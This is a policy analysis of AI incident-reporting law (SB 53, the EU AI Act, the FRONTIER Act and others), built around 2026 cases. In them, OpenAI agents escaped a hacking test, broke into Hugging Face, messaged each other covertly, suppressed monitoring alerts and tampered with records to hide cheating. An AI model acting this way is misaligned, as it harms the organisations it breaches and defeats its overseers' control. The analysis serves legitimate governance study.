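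A confidential report can still affect a market indirectly. If the European Commission read a Model Report and ordered the developer to withdraw the model, customers and investors would react to the order rather than to the report. If officials were satisfied with the report, or never read it, customers and investors would learn nothing from it.

The law requires California to anonymise its annual summary of safety incidents, so customers who read in 2027 that several companies had reported serious incidents could not tell which suppliers to avoid. They might trust all developers a little less, which would hurt those with no incidents as much as those with several.

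Economic theory suggests that companies may publish voluntarily under a confidential regime. If companies can prove their quality at no cost, the best will publish, customers will assume the worst about the rest, and soon all but the worst will publish. Jin and Leslie compared cities in Los Angeles County that required restaurants to display their hygiene grades with cities that left the choice to owners, and found only a small difference in hygiene. They warn that owners in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become compulsory.

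Those restaurants had an official grade to put in the window. An AI developer could publish the Model Report it sent to the AI Office, but the Office does not grade these reports or confirm their accuracy, and publication would expose trade secrets and help attackers. The developer can safely advertise that it has filed a report, but every other company that signed the Code and kept its promises can do the same, and customers cannot find out whose report was better.

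## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who was told, when, and under what duty

In 2026 AI agents from several developers got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Nobody had directed them to attack those organisations. The table gives the dates for four of the cases.

| Case | Date of the event | When the developer knew | Who heard first from the developer | When the public learned | Did a law require a report? |
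|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from May | Hugging Face, on 20 July | Of the attack on 16 July, of OpenAI's role on 21 July | Not SB 53, in the state's view; arguably the AI Act |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | The Australian government, on 10 September | 10 September at the earliest | Neither law requires notice to Australia |
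| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Late July | The organisations and the European Commission | 30 July | Not SB 53, in the state's view; arguably the AI Act |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | From a newspaper report, which Google confirmed in September | Unclear |

The Australian government learned of the access to its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. That is more than five times the 15 days California allows for reporting, but legal deadlines run from the day a developer finds out, not from the day of the event. If the developer discovered the access in early September, its monitoring was poor but it reported quickly, whereas if it knew in June, it did not tell the government for most of the summer.

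California's and the EU's AI laws would not have brought the news to Australia any sooner. California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted by act legal, reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Neither law requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered, though other laws or contracts may.

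Google's case became public through the press. Officials may have received a confidential report in the months before that, but the public had no way to tell.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test of their hacking ability and went looking for the answers. They got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

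Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to examine its agents. On 20 July the two companies found that they were tracing the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

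Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, puts the delay at roughly ten days. By OpenAI's own dates, the delay came from the nine days it took to connect its agents to the attack, and it told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection.

But OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before 11 July:

- In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting internet access they were not supposed to have.
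- On 27 June staff looked into a security alert, traced it to agents taking the hacking test, and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal system, and took the system offline.
- On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software involved, about a flaw in it. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July.

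OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time what the agents' messages to each other meant. The software maker heard about the flaw within a day or so, as is customary in the industry, but no law clearly required OpenAI to tell any official about the agents that had exploited it.

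### The attack under SB 53

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack falls outside at least three of them.

**Interference with model weights.** Accessing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or stealing or altering them, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Neither company has reported an injury, so on their accounts this category doesn't apply, even if the agents interfered with weights.

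**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct closely matches the law's description, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. OpenAI reports that they obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. That is serious for Hugging Face but far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that the law describes.

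OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. John Lindsay of OpenAI told state legislators on 10 August that the term has both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not yet classify the incident.

**Deception of the developer** is the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm, and it is the closest fit. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own records so that the test would not reveal their cheating. The models' written reasoning was open about this.

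The last category covers deception only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", according to AGORA's copy of the law. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, summarises this as covering only events outside an evaluation, but the exception applies only to evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to tempt models into deceiving OpenAI, so the exception arguably does not apply.

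The deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI itself called the attack unprecedented, and a group of agents that can break into a well-defended company looks like evidence of greater danger. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off safeguards for the test, that the main model involved was a prototype it never meant to release, and that in a similar test its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and controls of its public products. These points are reasonable for customers' use of its models, but less reassuring about models that OpenAI runs internally without those controls.

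Jonathan Snow, the OES deputy director responsible for homeland security, said at the 10 August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He did not specify which threshold he meant, according to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan then listed the tests for compute, spending, deaths and damage, but neither she nor Snow mentioned deception.

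Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published evidence that the models had tampered with records, so he may not have known about it. OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement does not address the deception question either. If the fourth category applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August. OpenAI might answer that it discovered the deception only later, when it reviewed the models' reasoning.

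Anthropic's incidents are easier to exclude from SB 53's reporting duty. Kyla Guru, who manages the company's policy on cyber threats, told the hearing that its models had not broken out of anything. A testing partner had left the internet connection open, although the models had been told they had no access, and the models entered the systems of three real organisations whose names resembled those of the fictional targets. Nothing she described involved injury or a model deceiving Anthropic. She added that one of the models was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to report incidents involving such models.

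### The attack under the EU's definition

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on reporting such incidents expressly excludes general-purpose models, so it does not settle how the definition applies to them.

| Harm in the AI Act's definition | The attack on Hugging Face |
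|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None reported |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Unlikely, since Hugging Face is a platform for sharing models and stopped the attack within days |
| Breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Possible if the agents reached personal data; OpenAI says it found no evidence of broad access to customers' data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | The best fit, if code, credentials and servers count as property and the harm was serious |

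The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is clearer because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If its five-day deadline ran from 20 July, the first report was due by 25 July. OpenAI told the Commission before its own role became public, but the officials quoted in The Indian Express did not say whether it had filed a formal incident report.

The first report was arguably due earlier. If the compromise OpenAI found on 5 July was itself a serious breach, the deadline was 10 July, the day before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Officials could hardly have prevented the attack with a day's notice, and OpenAI might have seen the compromise as an internal security problem. But this is the only point at which a reporting duty might have given a regulator a warning before any outsider was badly affected.

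Herbosch warns that the duty may not cover some future attacks, such as those involving only unreleased models. In this attack, the prototype took part alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. If only the prototype had been involved, OpenAI could have argued more convincingly that the Act did not apply, since it regulates models on the European market.

### What the confidential files hide

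The public cannot tell whether OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face attack or, if it did, which harm it named and what it promised to change. The Commission has also confirmed little in another case.

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left messages for each other on DseWiki, a German site for software developers. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the activity, but declined to say when.

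The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question", because the Act requires reports without undue delay and the events began in the spring. A report filed in June would mean that the confidential system had worked without anyone outside noticing, but one filed after the researchers had published would have told officials little that was not already public.

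A cautious company may report an incident even when it believes the incident is not serious, so a report does not prove that the law required one. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, so a missing report, as in the RubyGems case, does not prove a violation either.

Outsiders who find an incident may also struggle to use the AI Office's three reporting channels. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. The second channel is for people with a professional connection to a developer, and the third is for companies that build on its models, so the four researchers would not obviously fit any of them. They could still write to the Commission or publish, as they did. OES accepts incident reports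 from anyone.

OES disclosed no more than the Commission did about what it had received. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come through its portal, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, but he gave no number.

### What publication and outside investigators added

Most of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from documents that no AI law required. Snow acknowledged at the hearing that information about the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents came from voluntary disclosure.

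In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The statement did not mention the alerts in June and early July. In an update a week later, OpenAI explained that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype not meant for release, and that the agents had also accessed accounts on four other services. The warning signs from May onwards appeared in the technical report of 26 August.

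Outside pressure probably helped produce these details, although OpenAI had already promised to share more when its investigation was complete. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July AI executives were calling for a fuller account, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Five days later, Forlini (2026) compared OpenAI unfavourably with Hugging Face in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

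Hugging Face also had to correct its account of the attack's length, the affected data and the role of a third party, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Early incident reports often contain such errors, and publication lets anyone point them out.

OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page report found that around 1,200 agents had used the secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The organisations examined the period from 7 to 13 July according to Fortune, or from 26 June to 13 July according to Pho. Both periods exclude the first signs in May.

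The terms of the investigation also limited what the researchers could conclude about OpenAI. Pho reports that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the report but said it contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures. His criticism is fair, because although the researchers had access that no outsider could have demanded, their report is much better evidence about the agents than about the people who were supposed to be watching them.

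After OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found the three breaches, some of which dated back to April and had gone unnoticed for up to four months. Guru told the hearing that the publicity had prompted the search. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, Anthropic might have learned of the danger later, or only if officials had been willing and able to warn it.

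A detailed public account may also help attackers, who OpenAI expects will copy the way its agents worked together. OpenAI reduced this risk by reporting the software flaws to the manufacturer before describing them publicly.

### The argument over California's law

Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the limits in SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the law would produce. That may be true of these incidents, but a company that prefers silence doesn't have to give a voluntary account.

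Senator Scott Wiener blamed Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He told Mission Local that critics had dismissed the risks as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He believes the bill would have covered the attack, which is plausible because it defined an incident by whether an event increased the risk of critical harm, not by whether someone had already been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed that the attack increased that risk. The bill's outside audits might also have examined the company's safeguards, which METR and Redwood could not do.

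Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 and that its drafters had designed it to be updated as threats changed. Snow said OES was evaluating the thresholds. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better.

OpenAI changed its position on AI safety legislation in August. It had opposed SB 1047, and McKay reports in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* that OpenAI and Meta also lobbied against SB 53. After the attack, OpenAI's leaders called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Lindsay told the hearing that governments should set clear and enforceable requirements, including a duty to report serious safety incidents. The change may be sincere, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, because a stronger law would bind its competitors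 too and the additional incident reports would remain confidential under SB 53.

Legislators have since proposed new rules, but it is not obvious which incidents developers should have to report. A law that covers only incidents causing deaths or a billion dollars in damage will miss attacks like the one on Hugging Face. If California instead required a report every time a developer lost control of an agent, OpenAI alone would have had to file more than 80 for the cases it disclosed to the Attorney General, and OES would have had to work out which of them mattered.

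## Dividing information between agencies, auditors and the public

Legislators who widen the list of reportable incidents also have to decide who will read the reports. Under SB 53, access mostly depends on the type of document. Safety frameworks are public, while incident reports go to the state. But a single document can contain both harmless and dangerous facts, so some researchers and legislators propose giving agencies, auditors and the public different amounts of detail about the same event.

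### The argument for secrecy

The facts that help an official judge a risk often help an attacker too. If a developer describes what its monitoring system misses, an agency can use the description to judge how serious the gap is, but a dishonest employee can use it to work out how to steal the model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that an AI model with aims its developer did not intend could also use such details to evade its safeguards. That worry seems more realistic now that OpenAI has disclosed that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts.

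Publication can also change how companies compete. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one developer revealed a large shift of computing power to internal research, rivals might feel compelled to speed up theirs. Publishing the business secret would then harm the public as well as the company.

The argument about candour concerns information that developers might never produce. Kolt and colleagues note that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A company that expects critics to see its model's success rate on a hacking task has a reason to give the model one attempt instead of ten.

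Supporters of publication can answer that companies can redact dangerous details, and that outsiders mostly need safer facts, such as whether a test took place and what the company did about the result. They can add that a company that fears an investigation will be guarded with a regulator even if its report stays confidential. If companies fear lawsuits, the law can restrict how courts and regulators use a report without hiding it from everyone else. Kolt and colleagues suggest such "safe harbours", modelled on environmental and financial regulation. A safe harbour would not protect companies from embarrassment, which remains a reason to keep reports confidential.

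### The argument for publication

Secrecy can protect officials as well as companies. When an agency does not respond to a confidential report, outsiders cannot tell whether the report was good or whether it was weak and nobody read it. They also cannot easily detect regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Officials may hope to work for the companies later, depend on them for expertise, or face political pressure to leave them alone, so capture rarely requires bribery.

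Publication gives critics information to compare with the agency's conduct, though it does not prevent regulatory capture. One competent reader can be enough, as The Midas Project showed when it challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Some supporters also expect publication to start a "race to the top". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this argument in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, supporting a House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the largest models. There is little evidence so far that customers reward safer companies.

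Defenders of secrecy can reply that officials can be overseen in private, by legislators who receive classified briefings and auditors who read unredacted files. That is a good answer if the overseers see the files, but California's legislature will get only an anonymised summary of incident reports. More overseers also give spies more places to attack, although a single recipient would hold every developer's weaknesses in one database.

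### Matching the information to the recipient

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues made an early attempt to avoid this choice by sorting information by subject. Details of training runs, data and planned uses go only to government. Information about risks, harms and safeguards also goes to other developers and to independent experts in universities and civil society, who must have strong information security.

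An incident report for rival developers would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, data and compute. Within government, a biosecurity agency might receive pathogen evidence that other departments do not see.

To get companies to take part, Kolt and colleagues propose reciprocity, in which only developers that contribute information receive any. They also suggest that developers post a bond and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. These incentives matter less when reporting is mandatory, but reciprocity could still encourage companies to share more than the law requires. If OpenAI had told other developers in June 2026 about its agents' secret messages, Anthropic might have searched its own test records weeks earlier, though OpenAI would first have had to understand the messages itself.

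The scheme has two weaknesses. Its categories overlap, because a method for making a model follow instructions can be both a safeguard and a commercially valuable capability. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this and give examples instead of a precise boundary. The scheme also leaves out the public, who would depend on the chosen experts and officials to speak up. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, an AI developer where two co-authors also worked. That may have influenced the paper's attention to trade secrets, though most of the other authors came from universities and research institutes.

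### What to disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues consider what information about models SB 53's internal-use summaries should contain, which the law does not specify. The paper covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, producing training data or testing other models. It includes models that customers can also buy, because the risk comes from their work inside the company.

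They divide the information into four categories and suggest a public summary and a fuller confidential version for each.

| Category | Examples | Main risks of publishing it | Suggested division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models surpass public ones; their share of internal computing | Reveals strategy and may make rivals speed up | Broad figures in public, exact ones in confidence |
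| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they work without human direction | Reveals working methods and draws criticism of weak oversight | General description in public, specific systems in confidence |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it | Shows attackers the gaps | Outline in public, test results through secure channels |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; planned responses to alarming behaviour | Embarrasses the company and lets rivals excuse weak rules by comparison | Summary in public, access details and audits in confidence |

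If a company cannot provide everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the alarming behaviour it watches for and its planned response, the gap between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews. The last item is well chosen, because a reported fall from 90% to 20% would reveal a great deal about the company's reliance on AI without disclosing any code.

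They recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Scheduled reports suit internal use better than system cards, which companies publish only when they release a model.

Charnock and colleagues are less convincing when they claim that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. They reason that written reports create a record regulators can use if a claim later proves false. But someone has to discover that it is false, which they concede is hard for outsiders. A better safeguard is the kind of testing they cite, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found new vulnerabilities. METR has since assessed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All of this access was voluntary, so a company with more to hide could have refused.

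### One test result in three versions

Suppose a company tests whether its new model helps people with no biology training plan laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen. It recruits 40 volunteers. Twenty may use only the internet, and twenty may also use the model with its safeguards switched off. Expert biologists then mark the written plans. Four people pass in the internet group and eleven in the model group.

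The pass rate rises from 20% to 55%, a difference of 35 percentage points. The company's safety framework requires extra safeguards if the difference exceeds 25 points, so the company has to add them. With so few volunteers, the 95% margin of error is about 28 points either way, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 63 points.

Kolt and colleagues list biological information a developer could report, including test methods, the testers' skills and how much the model adds to existing tools. The table shows one way to divide this information between agencies, auditors and the public.

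| Part of the result | Biosecurity agency | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of volunteers, pass rates and margin of error | Full | Full | Full |
| The company's threshold and what it did | Full | Full | Full, with security details of the safeguards removed |
| How testers prompted and adjusted the model | Full | Full | General description |
| The pathogen and the steps where the model helped | Full | Code names, unless a cleared biologist needs more | Nothing, with a note that the company removed it |
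| Volunteers' plans and the model's answers | Full | Marks, plus samples to read on the company's premises | Nothing |

The agency needs the dangerous details because it might warn suppliers of biological materials about a particular kind of order. The auditor needs the test scores and method to check that the company kept unfavorable results and added the safeguards before release. A public reader can see that the model crossed the company's own threshold and can ask what changed.

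The public version should include the numbers, because "provided some assistance" could describe a difference of 7 points or 63. It should also give the number of volunteers, since a company that preferred an inconclusive answer could double the margin of error by testing a quarter as many people.

Publishing a 35-point difference tells terrorists that the model is useful, though not how. The company could reduce the risk by publishing only after outside testers confirm that the safeguards work. An auditor who sees only code names cannot judge whether the company chose a realistic pathogen, so at least one member of the audit team would need expertise in biology and permission to see the name.

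### Six laws and proposals compared

Legislators have begun to write divisions like this into law, though usually with less detail. The grid compares one enacted state law, three bills in Congress, a company's draft and a set of recommendations to California's legislature.

| Law or proposal | What developers report | Recipient | What the public sees | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incidents, internal-use risks | The public for frameworks; a state office for the rest | Frameworks and the office's annual reports | The state Attorney General can sue |
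| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frameworks, model reports, audits, incidents, internal-use risks | The Commerce Department, licensed auditors, state attorneys general who opt in, the public | Frameworks, model reports and audits, with redactions | Commerce can suspend a model; federal and state attorneys general can sue |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Dangerous behaviour and capabilities, thefts of weights, some near misses | Commerce, which informs congressional leaders | Nothing | Commerce can respond to a danger and fine companies that fail to report |
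| Senate disclosure bill | Disclosures by certain AI companies | Mainly the public, judging by the sponsors' earlier letter | The disclosures | The FTC |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Safety plans, model reports, major incidents | The public for plans and model reports; Commerce for incidents | Plans and model reports | Commerce can ask a judge to halt a model |
| California's recommendations | Incidents, auditors' findings, compute used to automate AI development | State agencies and licensed auditors | Whatever new state transparency standards require | State officials can order a shutdown, subject to court review |

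New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's. Her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must also send confidential quarterly summaries of internal-use risks. Without an outside auditor, the new office has to judge those summaries itself.

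### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, divides information most carefully. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the confidential reports. A developer could redact its published documents to protect, for example, trade secrets or public safety, but would have to justify each redaction. It would also have to send the Under Secretary the complete version, which SB 53 does not require.

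The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". Unlike an auditor in Illinois, the organization would judge whether the company's framework is good enough. It would see unredacted records and, at least every six months, report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings before officials read them.

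The company would publish a redacted version of the assessment within 30 days. If a federal official or a participating state attorney general thought the company had removed too much, the Under Secretary could read the full text in private and decide whether the redactions were justified. None of the existing US frontier AI laws covered here assigns this review to an official.

The draft is less clear about the simpler compliance audit, which somewhat smaller developers would also need. One clause lets officials see the redacted audit report on request, but the general redaction rule would give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything a company publishes with redactions. Congress would need to decide which provision applies.

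The bill would also have covered the Hugging Face attack more easily than SB 53. It counts "loss of control" as an incident even if nobody is killed or injured, and requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If that period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on 23 July. An official could argue that it started with the security alert in June. The bill does not define loss of control, so companies would probably disagree about whether cases like this one count.

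The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The bill sets the same level of harm for a catastrophe as SB 53, so officials probably could not have used this power over Hugging Face alone.

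Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses auditors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That flexibility is useful because tests become outdated quickly, but it also moves much of the judgement to private firms that the developers hire. The bill would shield licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main check on a lenient auditor would be the loss of its licence.

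Sharing reports with the states would make capture harder to hide, since an attorney general from another party could see what Commerce had received. It would also give spies more offices to target. If all 50 state attorneys general opted in and each office had an independent 1-in-200 chance of a leak each year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 22%, compared with 0.5% for a single office. The real figures are unknown, but the added risk is a reason to let state officials read reports on a secure federal system rather than send them copies.

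### Reports that officials may not use to regulate

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June, would keep almost all reported information confidential and give developers seven days to report. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government needs information "to act quickly". His purpose is situational awareness, as it was for BIS in 2024.

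The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) defines reportable activity broadly. It includes a model's attempts to resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access, and evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research without prompting, if the developer believes this could have serious consequences. It covers a near miss only if luck or an outsider prevented the harm. If the company's own safeguards prevented it, the model's behaviour might still be reportable in itself.

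In return, the bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate that company. Officials could still respond to a danger, punish a failure to report, or bring a case with evidence they had found independently. This is an unusually strong form of the safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues recommended, and it addresses the worry about candour better than any other proposal in the grid.

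If a report revealed that a company had no monitoring at all, Commerce could try to contain the danger but might have to avoid any step that looked like regulating the company. The public would not learn of the report. Congressional leaders and certain committee chairs would hear about the most serious reports within 48 hours and might object if Commerce did nothing, but they would be relying on Commerce's account.

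### The Senate bill and Anthropic's draft

A bill from four senators, two from each party, would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 24 September 2026). In a letter that Sen. Britt's office published, the senators called system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". Current system cards fall short of nutrition labels because developers choose their own safety tests. An FTC rule would help buyers much more if it standardised the tests as well as requiring the cards.

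Anthropic's draft bill combines published and confidential reporting. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report from 16 October, adds that evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk.

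Under the draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it do so itself. The draft also bars every other federal body from suspending a model. A judge would be a useful check on an official who acts for political reasons, but might be too slow if agents were already spreading through other companies' systems. Anthropic has an interest in this clause because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

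### California's recommendations

Newsom's advisers want California to get more information from AI developers and to be able to do more with it. His September order asked how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the resulting recommendations, which he unveiled on 18 November, would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

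Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises a plan for California to set minimum safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to each company. Licensed auditors would test developers against these standards at every stage from training to release. The auditors would send state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). Illinois requires only the redacted report.

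The advisers also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Having the state make the assignments would reduce that pressure, though it might give auditors more reason to please the state.

In an emergency, officials could order a company to shut down a model at once, which no California official can do now. The company could then ask a court to block the order.

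### What would happen to state duties

The federal proposals differ most sharply over whether states could keep their own reporting rules.

| Law or proposal | Effect on state duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Adds New York's duties to those of California and Illinois | Enacted, taking effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Overrides state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Not law; a lead sponsor is reworking the text |
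| AI Incident Reporting Act | Leaves state duties in place, but stops states using the federal reports to regulate | Not law; the last recorded step is referral to a House committee in June |
| Senate disclosure bill | Depends on whether the final text overrides state law; without such a clause, state duties would normally continue | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft | Overrides some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | A private draft in early November |
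| California's recommendations | Would add to California's duties | Not binding; the legislature returns on 7 December |

In April, Mondaq reported when New York's rules would start, and in October WXXI News reported that developers would have to register from November. Companies that train frontier models are therefore preparing for New York's rules while Congress considers cancelling them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists one for Moran's bill. The FRONTIER Act's override clause may change, because a sponsor is still reworking it.

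As introduced, the clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas it covers. A state could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they predate the clause. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. That statement makes the argument harder but does not bind a court.

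California might have to stop enforcing its law, SB 53, months before the federal duties replaced it. The federal override of state law has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, and Commerce would have 180 days to open its channel for incident reports. The federal ban on misleading statements is also narrower than California's, since it covers only statements that a developer knowingly makes in its reports on new models.

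States would keep some powers. The bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on such laws. It is less certain that the proposed shutdown power would survive. A shutdown order is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report, and the bill's limit on emergency orders applies only to federal officials, but a developer could still argue that a state order conflicts with the federal scheme.

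Supporters of a federal override are right that a developer could otherwise owe several states different reports on the same incident. A single federal standard would also make companies' documents easier to compare. But if Commerce neglected the reports, states would have much less power to compensate. The FRONTIER Act reduces that risk by letting state attorneys general receive the confidential reports and sue under federal law. Anthropic wrote in June that without a strong federal law, states should keep full authority to legislate. Its own draft would remove part of that authority, so states would want to know whether the federal law was strong enough before agreeing to it.
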